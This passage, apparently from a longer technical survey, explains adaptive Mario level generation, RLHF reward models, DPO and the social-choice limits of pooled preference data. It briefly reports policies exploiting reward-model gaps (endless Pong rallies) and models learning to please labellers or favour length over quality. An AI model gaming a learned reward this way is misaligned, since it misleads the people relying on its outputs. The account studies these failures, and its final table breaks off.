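Shaker and colleagues ran most of their tests on two programs that play Mario, one that ran, jumped and fired almost constantly and one that walked, jumping only when necessary. Predicted fun averaged 69 per cent for the first and 81 per cent for the second, and the adapted levels scored higher than random ones. The researchers say they are not claiming that the programs had fun. For four human players, the average prediction was between 81 and 94 per cent. When ten people, including these four, compared a random level with the first adapted one, 60 per cent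 preferred the adapted level. If all ten had chosen at random, six or more would have preferred the adapted level 38 per cent of the time. As with Bug-Smasher, there was clear evidence that adapting the game raised the predicted score, but hardly any that it raised enjoyment.

In the same year, a competition described in *The 2010 Mario AI Championship* (Shaker, Togelius and colleagues, 2011) invited programmers to submit software that generated levels to suit individual players.

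The designers' choice of settings may also have been part of the problem. In *Crowd-Sourcing the Aesthetics of Platform Games*, Shaker, Yannakakis and Togelius collected comparisons from 780 players of 40 shorter levels, and asked about engagement instead of fun. This time the settings included the numbers of enemies, boxes and power-ups (items that make Mario bigger or let him shoot). Levels with more power-ups were significantly more engaging, which gave designers something they could change, as the gaps had not.

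The best model of engagement in this study reached 84 per cent accuracy using the level settings and short patterns in the players' actions, sampled every quarter of a second. Without the settings, accuracy was only 67 per cent. The settings made much less difference with the six other kinds of input the researchers tried, changing accuracy by anything from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 3. The researchers also tried 30 network shapes for every set of inputs, and one unusually good result among so many attempts may be partly luck.

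Shaker and colleagues also tested whether the models worked on different levels and players. They applied the 2010 models to the new data and the new models to the 2010 data, treating fun and engagement as the same thing. Accuracy ranged from 41 to 67 per cent. The 2010 model of frustration was right 89 per cent of the time on its own data but only 41 per cent of the time on the new data, which is worse than guessing. The test was demanding, because the new levels were about a third as long and players found it harder to say which of two short games was more frustrating. But a program that builds levels to raise a score also produces levels unlike the original ones, and these results give little reason to trust the score on those levels.

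*Evolving Personalized Content for Super Mario Bros Using Grammatical Evolution*, by Shaker, Yannakakis and colleagues, describes the next system, which departed much further from the original levels. A program assembled levels from platforms, gaps, enemies and other pieces according to a set of rules. It started with 100 random levels and improved them over 50 generations, keeping those with the highest predicted engagement for a particular player. This let it search a far larger range of levels than the 12,000 settings of 2010. Shaker and colleagues warned that the predictions would only estimate quality, because the model was based on levels from a different generator.

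The system was tested on two game-playing programs with contrasting styles. The model rated a flat level with some coins as most engaging for the slower program, and a level with gaps and enemies but no coins as most engaging for the faster one, so the system was adapting to the style of play. Predicted engagement averaged 74 and 78 per cent, but this could not be checked against reported preferences because the players were programs. Raising one predicted score also changed the others. The model predicted that more engaging levels would also be more frustrating for the fast program but less frustrating for the slow one.

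Later models can work with much shorter stretches of play. Melhart, Liapis and Yannakakis (2021), in *Towards General Models of Player Experience*, used data from 122 people who played nine racing, shooting and platform games and recorded how their arousal, or level of excitement, rose and fell. The researchers trained a model to predict whether arousal in each three-second stretch was higher or lower than the average of everything before it. When they tested the model on an unseen game from the same genre, accuracy averaged up to 74 per cent across the genres and reached 86 per cent for some shooting games.

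A controller could use such a model every few seconds, whereas the Bug-Smasher controller had to wait 45 seconds. But arousal is not the same as enjoyment, since a frustrated player can be highly aroused. Melhart and colleagues also found that much of the accuracy came from time-related measurements, such as the seconds since the game began. These help predict when players will be excited, but a designer who wants a more exciting opening cannot change how much time has passed.

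## Reward models: training AI systems on human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the same structure as the Bug-Smasher study by Yannakakis and Hallam, with a reward model in place of the model of fun and a policy in place of the controller.

| Part of the method | Bug-Smasher | A chatbot trained with RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Item | A 90-second game | An answer to a prompt |
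| Question | Which game was more fun? | Which answer is better? |
| Judge | The child who played both games | A paid contractor, who usually did not write the prompt |
| Score | The output of a network with 20 internal units | The output of a network with up to billions of weights |
| Fitting | Evolution | Maximum likelihood, using gradients |
| Controller | Rules that change two settings up to three times a game | A policy trained by reinforcement learning |

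The networks are fitted differently because they differ in size. The Bug-Smasher network had about 100 weights, so an evolutionary algorithm could find good values. The reward model used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT had 6 billion (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The Bradley-Terry likelihood changes smoothly with the scores, so a computer can calculate its gradient, which gives the direction in which to change all the weights at once. Evolutionary algorithms don't use a gradient, and *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) notes that they usually converge more slowly than methods that do, especially for large networks.

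The controllers also differ in how many options they can search. Bug-Smasher had nine combinations of speed and spread. A language model that chooses from 50,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) can produce more than 10^225 different texts of 48 tokens. Reinforcement learning can therefore find high-scoring texts unlike any that people compared.

### Robots and video games

Christiano and colleagues built on earlier work that had trained policies on comparisons. They describe their basic approach as that of Riad Akrour and colleagues, who had published versions of it in 2012 and 2014. They took their method of asking for comparisons from a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues. Akrour's tasks were small, and the reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. Wilson's experiments used simulated answers instead of people's.

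Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, which let them train robots with dozens of moving parts, as well as policies that played Atari games from the screen image. They also asked people to compare short clips, whereas Akrour had asked about whole runs. This required about a hundred times as many comparisons, but less than ten times as much human time.

Contractors watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one in which "better things happen". They could also answer "tie", which counted as half a choice for each clip, or "can't tell", which the researchers discarded. Meanwhile, the policy kept acting and learning, and a program kept refitting the reward model to the new answers. The researchers covered the score on the Atari screens so the system could not learn the goal from the display.

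The contractors compared clips, but reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step. The researchers connected the two by assuming that a clip's score is the sum of the rewards for its steps:

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R1 − R2)))

where R1 and R2 are the two sums. If one clip has 25 steps worth 0.10 each and another has 25 steps worth 0.06 each, the sums are 2.5 and 1.5, and the model predicts that people will choose the first clip 73 per cent of the time.

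A sum of 2.5 could also come from a single step worth 2.5 and 24 steps worth nothing. The comparison fits both versions equally well. Other comparisons that include some of the same situations may narrow the possibilities, but nobody ever judges a single step. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue that the mismatch between judging whole clips and updating the policy on single steps severely limits what the policy can learn, so they update it on whole clips instead. Their method outperformed earlier ones on simulated robots, although a program with access to measures of true performance made the comparisons.

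The sum also leaves out what would happen after the clip ends. Suppose two clips show robots at the same average distance from a goal, but one robot is approaching it and the other is moving away. If the reward depends only on distance, the two sums are equal, although most people would prefer the robot that is approaching. Assmus and colleagues therefore let the predicted choice also depend on how well the robot would do after the clip ends.

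Among other changes to the basic method, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9 × P + 0.05. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, the chance of a mistake drops towards zero as the gap between two clips' scores grows. But a contractor can press the wrong key however different the clips are. If the gap is 10 and somebody picks the worse clip, the plain model gives that answer a probability of 0.00005, which lowers the log-likelihood by 10. With the allowance for random answers, the probability is 0.05 and the log-likelihood falls by only 3, so a few mistakes distort the scores much less.

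The researchers also fitted three reward models, each to a different random sample of the comparisons. They rescaled each model's rewards to a fixed standard deviation, then averaged the models' outputs. For the Atari games they chose a standard deviation of 0.05, which let them keep the training settings they used with the games' own rewards.

### What the 2017 experiments found

Most of the tests used tasks with a known reward, which the researchers hid from the system and used only to measure the results. On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so 700 took less than an hour of human work. Depending on the task, human answers were from half as efficient to just as efficient as error-free answers from a program. They were better than the program's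 answers for Ant, a four-legged robot, apparently because the contractors who gave them had been told to prefer a robot that stood upright.

The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the policies improved in most games, but often less than with the true reward. In Qbert, the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, the policy trained on human feedback did better than the standard algorithm trained on the true reward. The true reward only counts passing other cars, which an untrained policy rarely manages. The contractors also favoured clips that showed progress towards passing them.

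The human results come from a single run per task, and the researchers provided the comparisons themselves for two of the robots. The contractors also worked from a definition. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the instructions told them to prefer whichever robot moved further to the right and to use height as a tie-breaker. These tests show that comparisons can convey a quantity the researchers had already defined, which is easier than conveying one that nobody can define.

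A backflip is closer to the second case. The researchers did not know how to write a reward for it, but after 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, Hopper could perform repeated backflips and land upright. They also used 800 comparisons to teach a robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach a car in Enduro to stay level with the traffic. The evidence for these behaviours is a set of videos, and the researchers who judged the results also made the comparisons.

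Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. In these tests a program gave error-free answers in place of people, so the results concern training and not how reliable people are.

In one test, the researchers fitted the reward model to the true total reward for each clip, supplied by the program. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than these exact totals, so comparisons can have an advantage even when the judge makes no mistakes. The researchers think the totals were hard to predict because the size of the rewards varied a lot. On the Atari games, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. Christiano and colleagues say they used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them, but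 they did not measure this.

In another test, the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, and the results were poor. In Pong, a table-tennis game, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so they repeated the same moves in endless rallies. People had compared only the behavior of an early policy that could hardly play. As the policy improved, it reached situations that the comparisons hadn't covered, and the reward model scored them incorrectly. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

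Single frames worked much worse than clips for the same number of comparisons. Longer clips were more informative per comparison but less informative per frame, and people needed some time to understand even a very short clip. In some tasks, selecting pairs adaptively worked worse than choosing them at random.

### From clips to text

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Developers then usually train it to imitate examples of good answers, a stage called *supervised fine-tuning*. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that imitation does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. A person comparing two answers can take that difference into account.

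Early attempts to use comparisons for text had problems with the labellers, the people who judged the texts. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports low agreement on which texts were better, and calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labellers who supplied its training data. Good results would show that the model had learned to please the labellers, but not that their judgements captured what the researchers cared about. Stiennon and colleagues say that this earlier work produced summaries that the labellers rated highly but the researchers considered fairly poor.

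The reward model for text starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. The researchers replace its last layer, which gives a probability for each possible next token, with one that gives a single number. They then train it to minimise this loss:

loss = −average of ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the labeller chose, y_l is the answer the labeller rejected, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function. The formula is the negative Bradley-Terry log-likelihood divided by the number of comparisons. A comparison adds 0.13 to the total before averaging if the chosen answer's score is 2 higher than the rejected answer's, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the chosen answer's score is 2 lower.

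Ouyang and colleagues saved labelling time by asking for rankings. A labeller ranked four to nine answers to one prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons. These comparisons are strongly related, and when the researchers shuffled them all together, the reward model *overfitted*, meaning it learned details of the training data that did not help with new answers. Processing all the comparisons for one prompt together solved this problem. Rankings also remove a check on the choice model, because they cannot record circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

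### The objective and the KL penalty

Once the reward model is ready, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise

average score − β × KL divergence

The *KL divergence* measures how far the policy has moved from the *reference model*, the fine-tuned model it started as. It is the average, over the answers that the policy gives, of the natural logarithm ln(p/q), where p is the answer's probability under the policy and q is its probability under the reference model. If the reference model gives an answer 1 per cent of the time and the policy gives it 20 per cent of the time, the logarithm is ln 20, or 3.0. With β at 0.1, this takes 0.3 off the answer's reward.

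Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from giving the same kind of answer every time, and it keeps the policy's answers similar to the ones they trained the reward model on. Keeping the answers similar addresses the problem seen in Pong, where the policy reached situations that the comparisons had not covered.

The objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score ÷ β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives only two answers to a prompt, a dull one 90 per cent of the time and a good one 10 per cent of the time, and the good answer scores 1 point higher. The best policy gives the good answer 23 per cent of the time when β is 1, 45 per cent when β is 0.5, and more than 99.9 per cent when β is 0.1.

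Without a penalty, the best policy would always give the answer with the highest score, even if 40 per cent of people preferred another one. Other researchers call this *preference collapse* and have found that it particularly affects groups with few members in the data, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026).

Nobody can calculate the best policy directly for real answers, because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible text. Developers have instead approximated it by trial and error, most often with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores the complete answer, and PPO makes the tokens of well-scored answers more likely.

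### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons of summaries. They gave the labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and monitored their work. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77 per cent of the comparisons that both judged, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73 per cent.

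Labellers then compared each model's summaries with those written by the people who wrote the posts. They preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on comparisons, 61 per cent of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43 per cent of the time. A model with 6.7 billion weights, also trained on comparisons, did better than both.

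Some of this improvement came from the trained models having learned to write longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. After an adjustment for length, labellers' preference for the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries over the human ones fell by roughly five percentage points, to about 65 per cent. Length also explained about a third of that model's lead over an imitation model of the same size.

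The models trained on comparisons also had more human labour behind them. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours, and the researchers were unable to have people spend as long writing high-quality summaries for the other models to imitate. The results show that adding comparisons improved the summaries, but not that comparisons were the best use of those hours.

To test the reward models, labellers made small edits that improved summaries. The largest model scored the edited version higher 83 per cent of the time, almost as often as other people preferred it (84 per cent). When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97 per cent of the time. But it had learned to favour longer summaries more than the labellers did. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the model scored the edited version higher only 63 per cent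 of the time, compared with 76 per cent for people.

A fixed formula was not enough to judge summaries. ROUGE, a standard quality measure based on word overlap with a human summary, matched labellers' preferences about 57 per cent of the time on summaries from the imitation models. On summaries from the model trained with human feedback, it matched them about 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. The reward models matched them 62 per cent of the time on these better summaries.

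The method also works with models other than OpenAI's. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced the work with Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and showed how the results changed with model size.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to almost any task that customers gave GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for the imitation stage and ranked answers for the reward model. The imitation stage used roughly 13,000 prompts, the reward model stage 33,000 and the last stage 31,000. Most of the prompts came from users of OpenAI's service. The last stage needed no human judgements because the reward model scored the answers.

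In the final evaluation, labellers preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion weights, to GPT-3's answers 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They also preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion weights to those from the 175-billion-weight GPT-3.

These figures combine the effects of imitation and comparisons. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 73 per cent of the time over those of a 175-billion-parameter model that had only been through the imitation stage, so training on comparisons produced a large improvement of its own.

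The evaluation also partly addressed the 2019 warning about using the same judges twice. New labellers, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labellers. However, both groups came from the same recruitment companies, and Ouyang and colleagues say the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than to human values in general. The labellers also had to guess what the prompt writers wanted, whereas the children in Bug-Smasher only reported their own enjoyment.

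During training, labellers put helpfulness to the user first, even if the request was potentially harmful, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers said they really cared about these. Despite this difference, InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on some measures of truthfulness and harmlessness. When the answer was supposed to use only information in the prompt, it invented facts 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It also produced somewhat less toxic text when asked to be respectful, but did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias.

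Training labellers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time, and the new labellers 77 per cent. The reward models predicted labellers' choices correctly 72 per cent of the time, or 70 per cent for labellers whose answers they had not been trained on. The highest accuracy a model could reach is probably above the labellers' rate of agreement. If every pair of outputs divided labellers 84 to 16, two labellers would agree 73 per cent of the time, but a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 84 per cent of the time. The limit would be as low as 73 per cent only if labellers were evenly split on some pairs and unanimous on all the others.

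Training on the reward model alone also made InstructGPT worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues largely corrected this by mixing in more of the original training, in which the model predicts ordinary text. Labellers liked the resulting answers about as much as before, so their preferences had barely reflected the lost abilities.

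### Training without a separate reward model

RLHF with PPO is complicated because developers have to train a reward model, generate new answers throughout training and run several large networks together. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. DPO can be derived in four steps from the exact solution to the RLHF objective.

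1. Write down the best policy. If π*(y) is its probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's, then π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z. The number Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. It is a sum over all possible answers, so nobody can calculate it in practice.
2. Take logarithms and solve for the score: r(y) = β × ln(π*(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) + β × ln Z.
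3. Subtract the score of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one. Both contain the same term, β × ln Z, because both answer the same prompt, so the term cancels.
4. Put this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, with the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown best policy. Maximum likelihood then means minimising this loss:

loss = −average of ln σ(β × ln(π(y_w) ÷ π_ref(y_w)) − β × ln(π(y_l) ÷ π_ref(y_l)))

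The example with the dull and the good answer shows this cancellation. With β at 0.5, the best policy raised the good answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.451 and lowered the dull one's from 0.90 to 0.549. Multiplying β by the natural logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one gives 0.753 for the good answer and −0.247 for the dull one. Adding the missing term, β × ln Z, which is 0.247, would restore the original scores of 1 and 0. But the two values already differ by 1, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the same prediction without that term.

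The derivation works because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on score differences, which is also why the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. The derivation also requires both answers to have the same prompt. If labellers compared answers to different prompts, each score would contain a different Z, and the two terms would not cancel.

The policy now acts as its own reward model, since β × ln(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) scores each answer. But the loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. If training halves the probability of the chosen answer and cuts the probability of the rejected answer to a tenth of its earlier value, the loss goes down, although the policy has become less likely to give the answer that people preferred. Raheja and Pochhi list this effect, called *likelihood displacement*, among the known failures of preference training, and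 attribute it to the limits of a fixed dataset.

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO using models of up to 6 billion weights. In the summarisation task, OpenAI's GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO's. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58 per cent of the time. The dialogue comparison was weaker because the only PPO model available to the researchers was no better than a model without PPO training.

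Raheja and Pochhi cite later findings that PPO does better than DPO when the comparisons are not varied enough. DPO in its original form learns only from the answers in its dataset, while PPO keeps generating new ones for the reward model to score. One remedy is to repeat DPO in rounds, collecting new comparisons of the current policy's answers each time. This brings back the continuing feedback that Christiano and colleagues found necessary in Pong.

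DPO can also produce infinite gaps between scores. A variant called *identity preference optimisation* trains towards a fixed gap instead. *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* replaces comparisons with a "good" or "bad" label for each response. These labels are easier to collect from ordinary use, but they again depend on how strict or generous each judge is.

Training robots requires a different method, because two clips rarely start from the same situation. Assmus and colleagues ask several judges about each pair and convert the share who chose the first clip into log-odds, which they use to estimate the difference in reward. The log-odds are infinite when the judges are unanimous. They train the policy directly on these estimates, without fitting a reward model. In simulated robot tasks and a language task, the method outperformed competing methods in most settings, particularly in long tasks.

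### Where comparisons come from now

Human comparisons are no longer the only source of training data for policies. If a program can check an answer, such as a sum or code that has to pass a test, the result of the check can serve as the reward. Comparisons remain useful for qualities that no program can verify, such as clarity or tact. An AI system can also make these comparisons, and Assmus and colleagues define the field as learning from the preferences of people or AI systems.

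How much each source contributes to today's leading chatbots is harder to establish. Raheja and Pochhi state that the sequence of imitation, reward model and PPO underlies GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and other leading models. Their statement supports calling this sequence the standard method of its time, but it does not show how many human comparisons went into any current system. OpenAI published the numbers of contractors and prompts and the rate of agreement for InstructGPT, and a reader would need similar figures to judge a newer model.

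Rafailov and colleagues describe one way to replace human judges with a language model. Researchers write a *rubric*, a description of what to look for, such as harmlessness, and the model compares answers according to it. People no longer make the individual judgements, but they still influence them indirectly, because the model was itself trained on human feedback.

The wording of the rubric can change which method wins. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 which summary better covered the important information, it chose DPO's over PPO's 47 per cent of the time. When they also asked which was more concise, the figure rose to 54 per cent. People chose DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time. With either wording, GPT-4 agreed with individual people on about two thirds of these comparisons, as often as people agreed with each other.

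## Choices that no single score can represent

Scores put items in an order, so they cannot represent a cycle, in which people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. A single score also doesn't show which people chose an item or how much the choice mattered to them. One number per item is not enough when choices form cycles or people disagree, and a remedy for one of these problems may not fix the other.

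### Cycles in one person's choices

Preferences are *transitive* if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky described experiments designed to make people break this rule. The first of his five gambles paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each of the others paid 25 cents less than the one before, but its probability of winning was higher by 1/24, so the last paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. Tversky showed the probabilities as shaded parts of a circle, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win.

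Several participants usually chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better chance of winning when comparing the first gamble with the last. These choices form a cycle, so no set of five scores can reproduce them. A simple rule that produces the cycle is to choose by prize when the probabilities are close and by probability when they are far apart.

Tversky had selected his eight participants from a group of 18 because they had shown signs of this pattern in a preliminary session. His results therefore show that such cycles can occur, but not how common they are. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed his data in 1985 and found a statistically significant violation of transitivity for only one of the eight. In 2011 Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued that the usual test confuses intransitive preferences with changing ones. A person might rank the options consistently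 on each occasion but change the ranking between occasions. They found that this explanation fitted nearly all the data they examined, including new data of their own.

### Cycles in a group

Pairwise choices can form a cycle even if every ranking behind them is consistent. This can happen when one person's ranking changes between choices, or when the rankings belong to different people. Suppose three equal groups of players rank three versions of a game. The first group ranks them A, B, C from best to worst, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the players then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

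The Bradley-Terry model gives all three versions the same score. The fitted scores depend only on total wins, and the totals are equal because each version wins 67 per cent of its comparisons with one rival and 33 per cent with the other. The model therefore predicts an even split for every pair, although each pair actually splits 67 to 33.

The designer can detect the cycle only by comparing all three pairs. If the designer compares only A with B and B with C, the fitted scores are 1.39 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C. These scores predict that 80 per cent of players prefer A to C, but only 33 per cent do. Leaving out a different pair would have given a different version the highest score.

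### A majority with little to gain

Suppose 60 people gain 1 unit of enjoyment from version A and nothing from B, while 40 people gain 10 units from B and nothing from A. If everyone reports their preference without error, A wins 60 to 40 and scores 0.41 higher. But A produces 60 units of enjoyment in total, and B produces 400.

The comparisons do not record this difference. If the 40 people each gained only 1 unit from B, every answer would stay the same, but A would produce the larger total.

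People's mistakes can show how much they stand to gain. Suppose each person chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model with their own gains as scores. The 60 people who gain 1 from A pick it only 73 per cent of the time, because so little is at stake, and the 40 who gain 10 from B almost always pick B. B then wins with 56 per cent of the choices. This works only if the smaller gain is small enough to cause many mistakes. If we triple the gains to 3 and 30, the first group picks A 95 per cent of the time and A wins again, with 57 per cent.

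Adding up people's enjoyment assumes that one person's unit of enjoyment equals another's, which comparisons cannot establish. Someone who rejects such totals may be content to let the majority win, but a designer who wants to maximise total enjoyment cannot be. The score does not show her when the majority's choice differs from the option that gives the most enjoyment.

Thurstone thought his Case II was safe only if the group of judges "is not split in some curious way". The group in this example is split in such a way, because each version delights some people and leaves the rest indifferent.

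### Pooled comparisons as an election

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to answers from people who disagree puts items in the same order as the *Borda count*. Their version of this voting rule ranks each item by its average share of wins against the others. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model's input, such as the judge's identity, mood or instructions.

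If A has a higher fitted score than B, the model predicts that A beats B and does better than B against every other item, so it predicts more total wins for A. Maximum likelihood makes predicted totals equal actual totals, so A must have won more often. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often, and a separate score for each item. A neural network that computes scores from features may not reach this result exactly.

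The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60 people rank three answers in the order A, B, C and 40 rank them in the order B, C, A, and each person judges every pair.

| Pair | Choices for the first answer | Choices for the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 | 40 |
| A and C | 60 | 40 |
| B and C | 100 | 0 |

A beats both B and C, but B has 140 wins in total to A's 120. The Bradley-Terry model therefore places B first and predicts that B beats A 58 per cent of the time. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A would have the higher score.

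Judges who understand this can exploit it by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 supporters of A pretend to prefer C to B, B drops to 80 wins and A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who provide comparisons for a chatbot may have the same incentive.

The order of the scores also depends on which pairs the researcher shows. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the Borda result to DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons. In one of their examples, two groups of equal size value three answers as follows.

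| Answer | Value to the first group | Value to the second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

If answer 3 makes up 2 per cent of the answers sampled for comparison, and the other two are equally common, DPO favours answer 2. If that share rises to 4 per cent, DPO favours answer 1, although nobody's preferences have changed. More data would not help, because the example already assumes an unlimited amount.

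In a second example, one group strongly favours long summaries, another strongly favours short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary has the lowest average value but ranks first, winning about 50.3 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others. This narrow margin would matter little if people only read the scores, but a policy trained hard enough on them would produce medium summaries almost every time.

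Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the fitted scores can put the items in order of average value. Under mild conditions, this happens if the deviations for all items are independent and have the same distribution, where a person's deviation is an item's value to that person minus its average value. Ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting this requirement. The 60 and 40 people do not meet it, because their enjoyment of B varies ten times as much as their enjoyment of A. They also prove that, in general, no procedure can always recover the order of average values from error-free comparisons of this kind, however many people answer.

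### Telling the groups apart

A researcher who could sort people into groups could fit separate scores for each group. But *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that one comparison per person may not reveal the groups. Two groups of equal size with exactly opposite tastes would split every pair 50 to 50, just as indifferent judges would.

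*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds that no statistical method can tell opposite tastes from indifference if the judges are anonymous and have to pick an answer. One solution is the four-alternative format, which lets judges say they have no preference. Another is to ask the same judge again. Judges with opposite tastes would mostly repeat their answers, while indifferent judges would change theirs about half the time.

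Chidambaram and colleagues propose asking each person to choose the best of three answers. Suppose half of users like length and half dislike it, so that each step from short to medium to long raises an answer's score by 3 for the first group and lowers it by 3 for the second. Users split evenly between any two of the answers, but only 5 per cent choose the medium answer from all three, compared with 33 per cent if everybody were indifferent. For their general result, they assume that each person's score is a weighted sum of known features and that the answers vary enough in those features.

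Without features, rankings of three answers may not be enough to identify the groups in a population. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers and two groups of equal size. In one version, the groups rank the answers A, B, C, D and B, A, D, C. In the other, they rank them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Rankings of any two or three of these answers give the same overall results in both versions, so only rankings of all four can tell the versions apart.

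Li and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first from all the answers and then from those that remain. With k groups, a ranking of 2k − 1 answers or fewer can leave the groups ambiguous, so three groups require at least six answers. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) proves that four or more answers are enough for two groups.

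Ambiguity may still be the exception when there are many items. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) concludes that pairwise data from two Bradley-Terry groups determine both sets of scores, except for special combinations that make up a negligible share of all the possibilities. This requires at least five items, which supply ten proportions for nine unknowns, counting both sets of scores and the size of one group. Equal groups with exactly opposite tastes are one such combination. Real groups are unlikely to be exactly opposite, but if they are nearly so, the researcher may need an impractical amount of data.

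### How much average welfare can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how bad the result can be for the average user. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio, with unlimited data, between the highest average utility any policy could achieve and the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half the average utility that was possible.

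They assume that each person's utility for any answer lies between 0 and 1, and that each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. The constant β describes how consistent people are. Someone with a utility of 1 for one answer and 0 for another chooses the first with log-odds of β. The researchers sample both answers in each pair independently from the same distribution.

If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

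D = (β ÷ 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) ÷ (1 − exp(−β))

when there are many possible answers. The proof describes a population in which a minority cares a lot about one answer. With β at 5, suppose 20 per cent of people have a utility of 1 for answer A and 0 for everything else. The other 80 per cent have a utility of 0 for A and 0.1 for every other answer. A wins about 50 per cent of its comparisons, and so does every other answer, so nothing in the data points to A. Yet A's average utility is 0.20 and that of the others is 0.08. A method that cannot identify A will almost always pick something 2.5 times worse.

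Without a limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model, RLHF picks the answer with the highest Borda count. Its distortion is then at most D² and, for large β, at least about β.

| β | How often a person picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | D, the distortion no method can avoid | D², the most RLHF can have without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
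| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The worst case gets worse when people choose more consistently, because their mistakes then carry less information about how much they care. When β is 1, RLHF always achieves at least 85 per cent of the best possible average.

This guarantee fails when the policy must stay close to the reference model. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with β. Their construction uses three answers, and with β = 5 it could look like this.

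| Answer | Utility to 97% of people | Utility to 3% of people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 |
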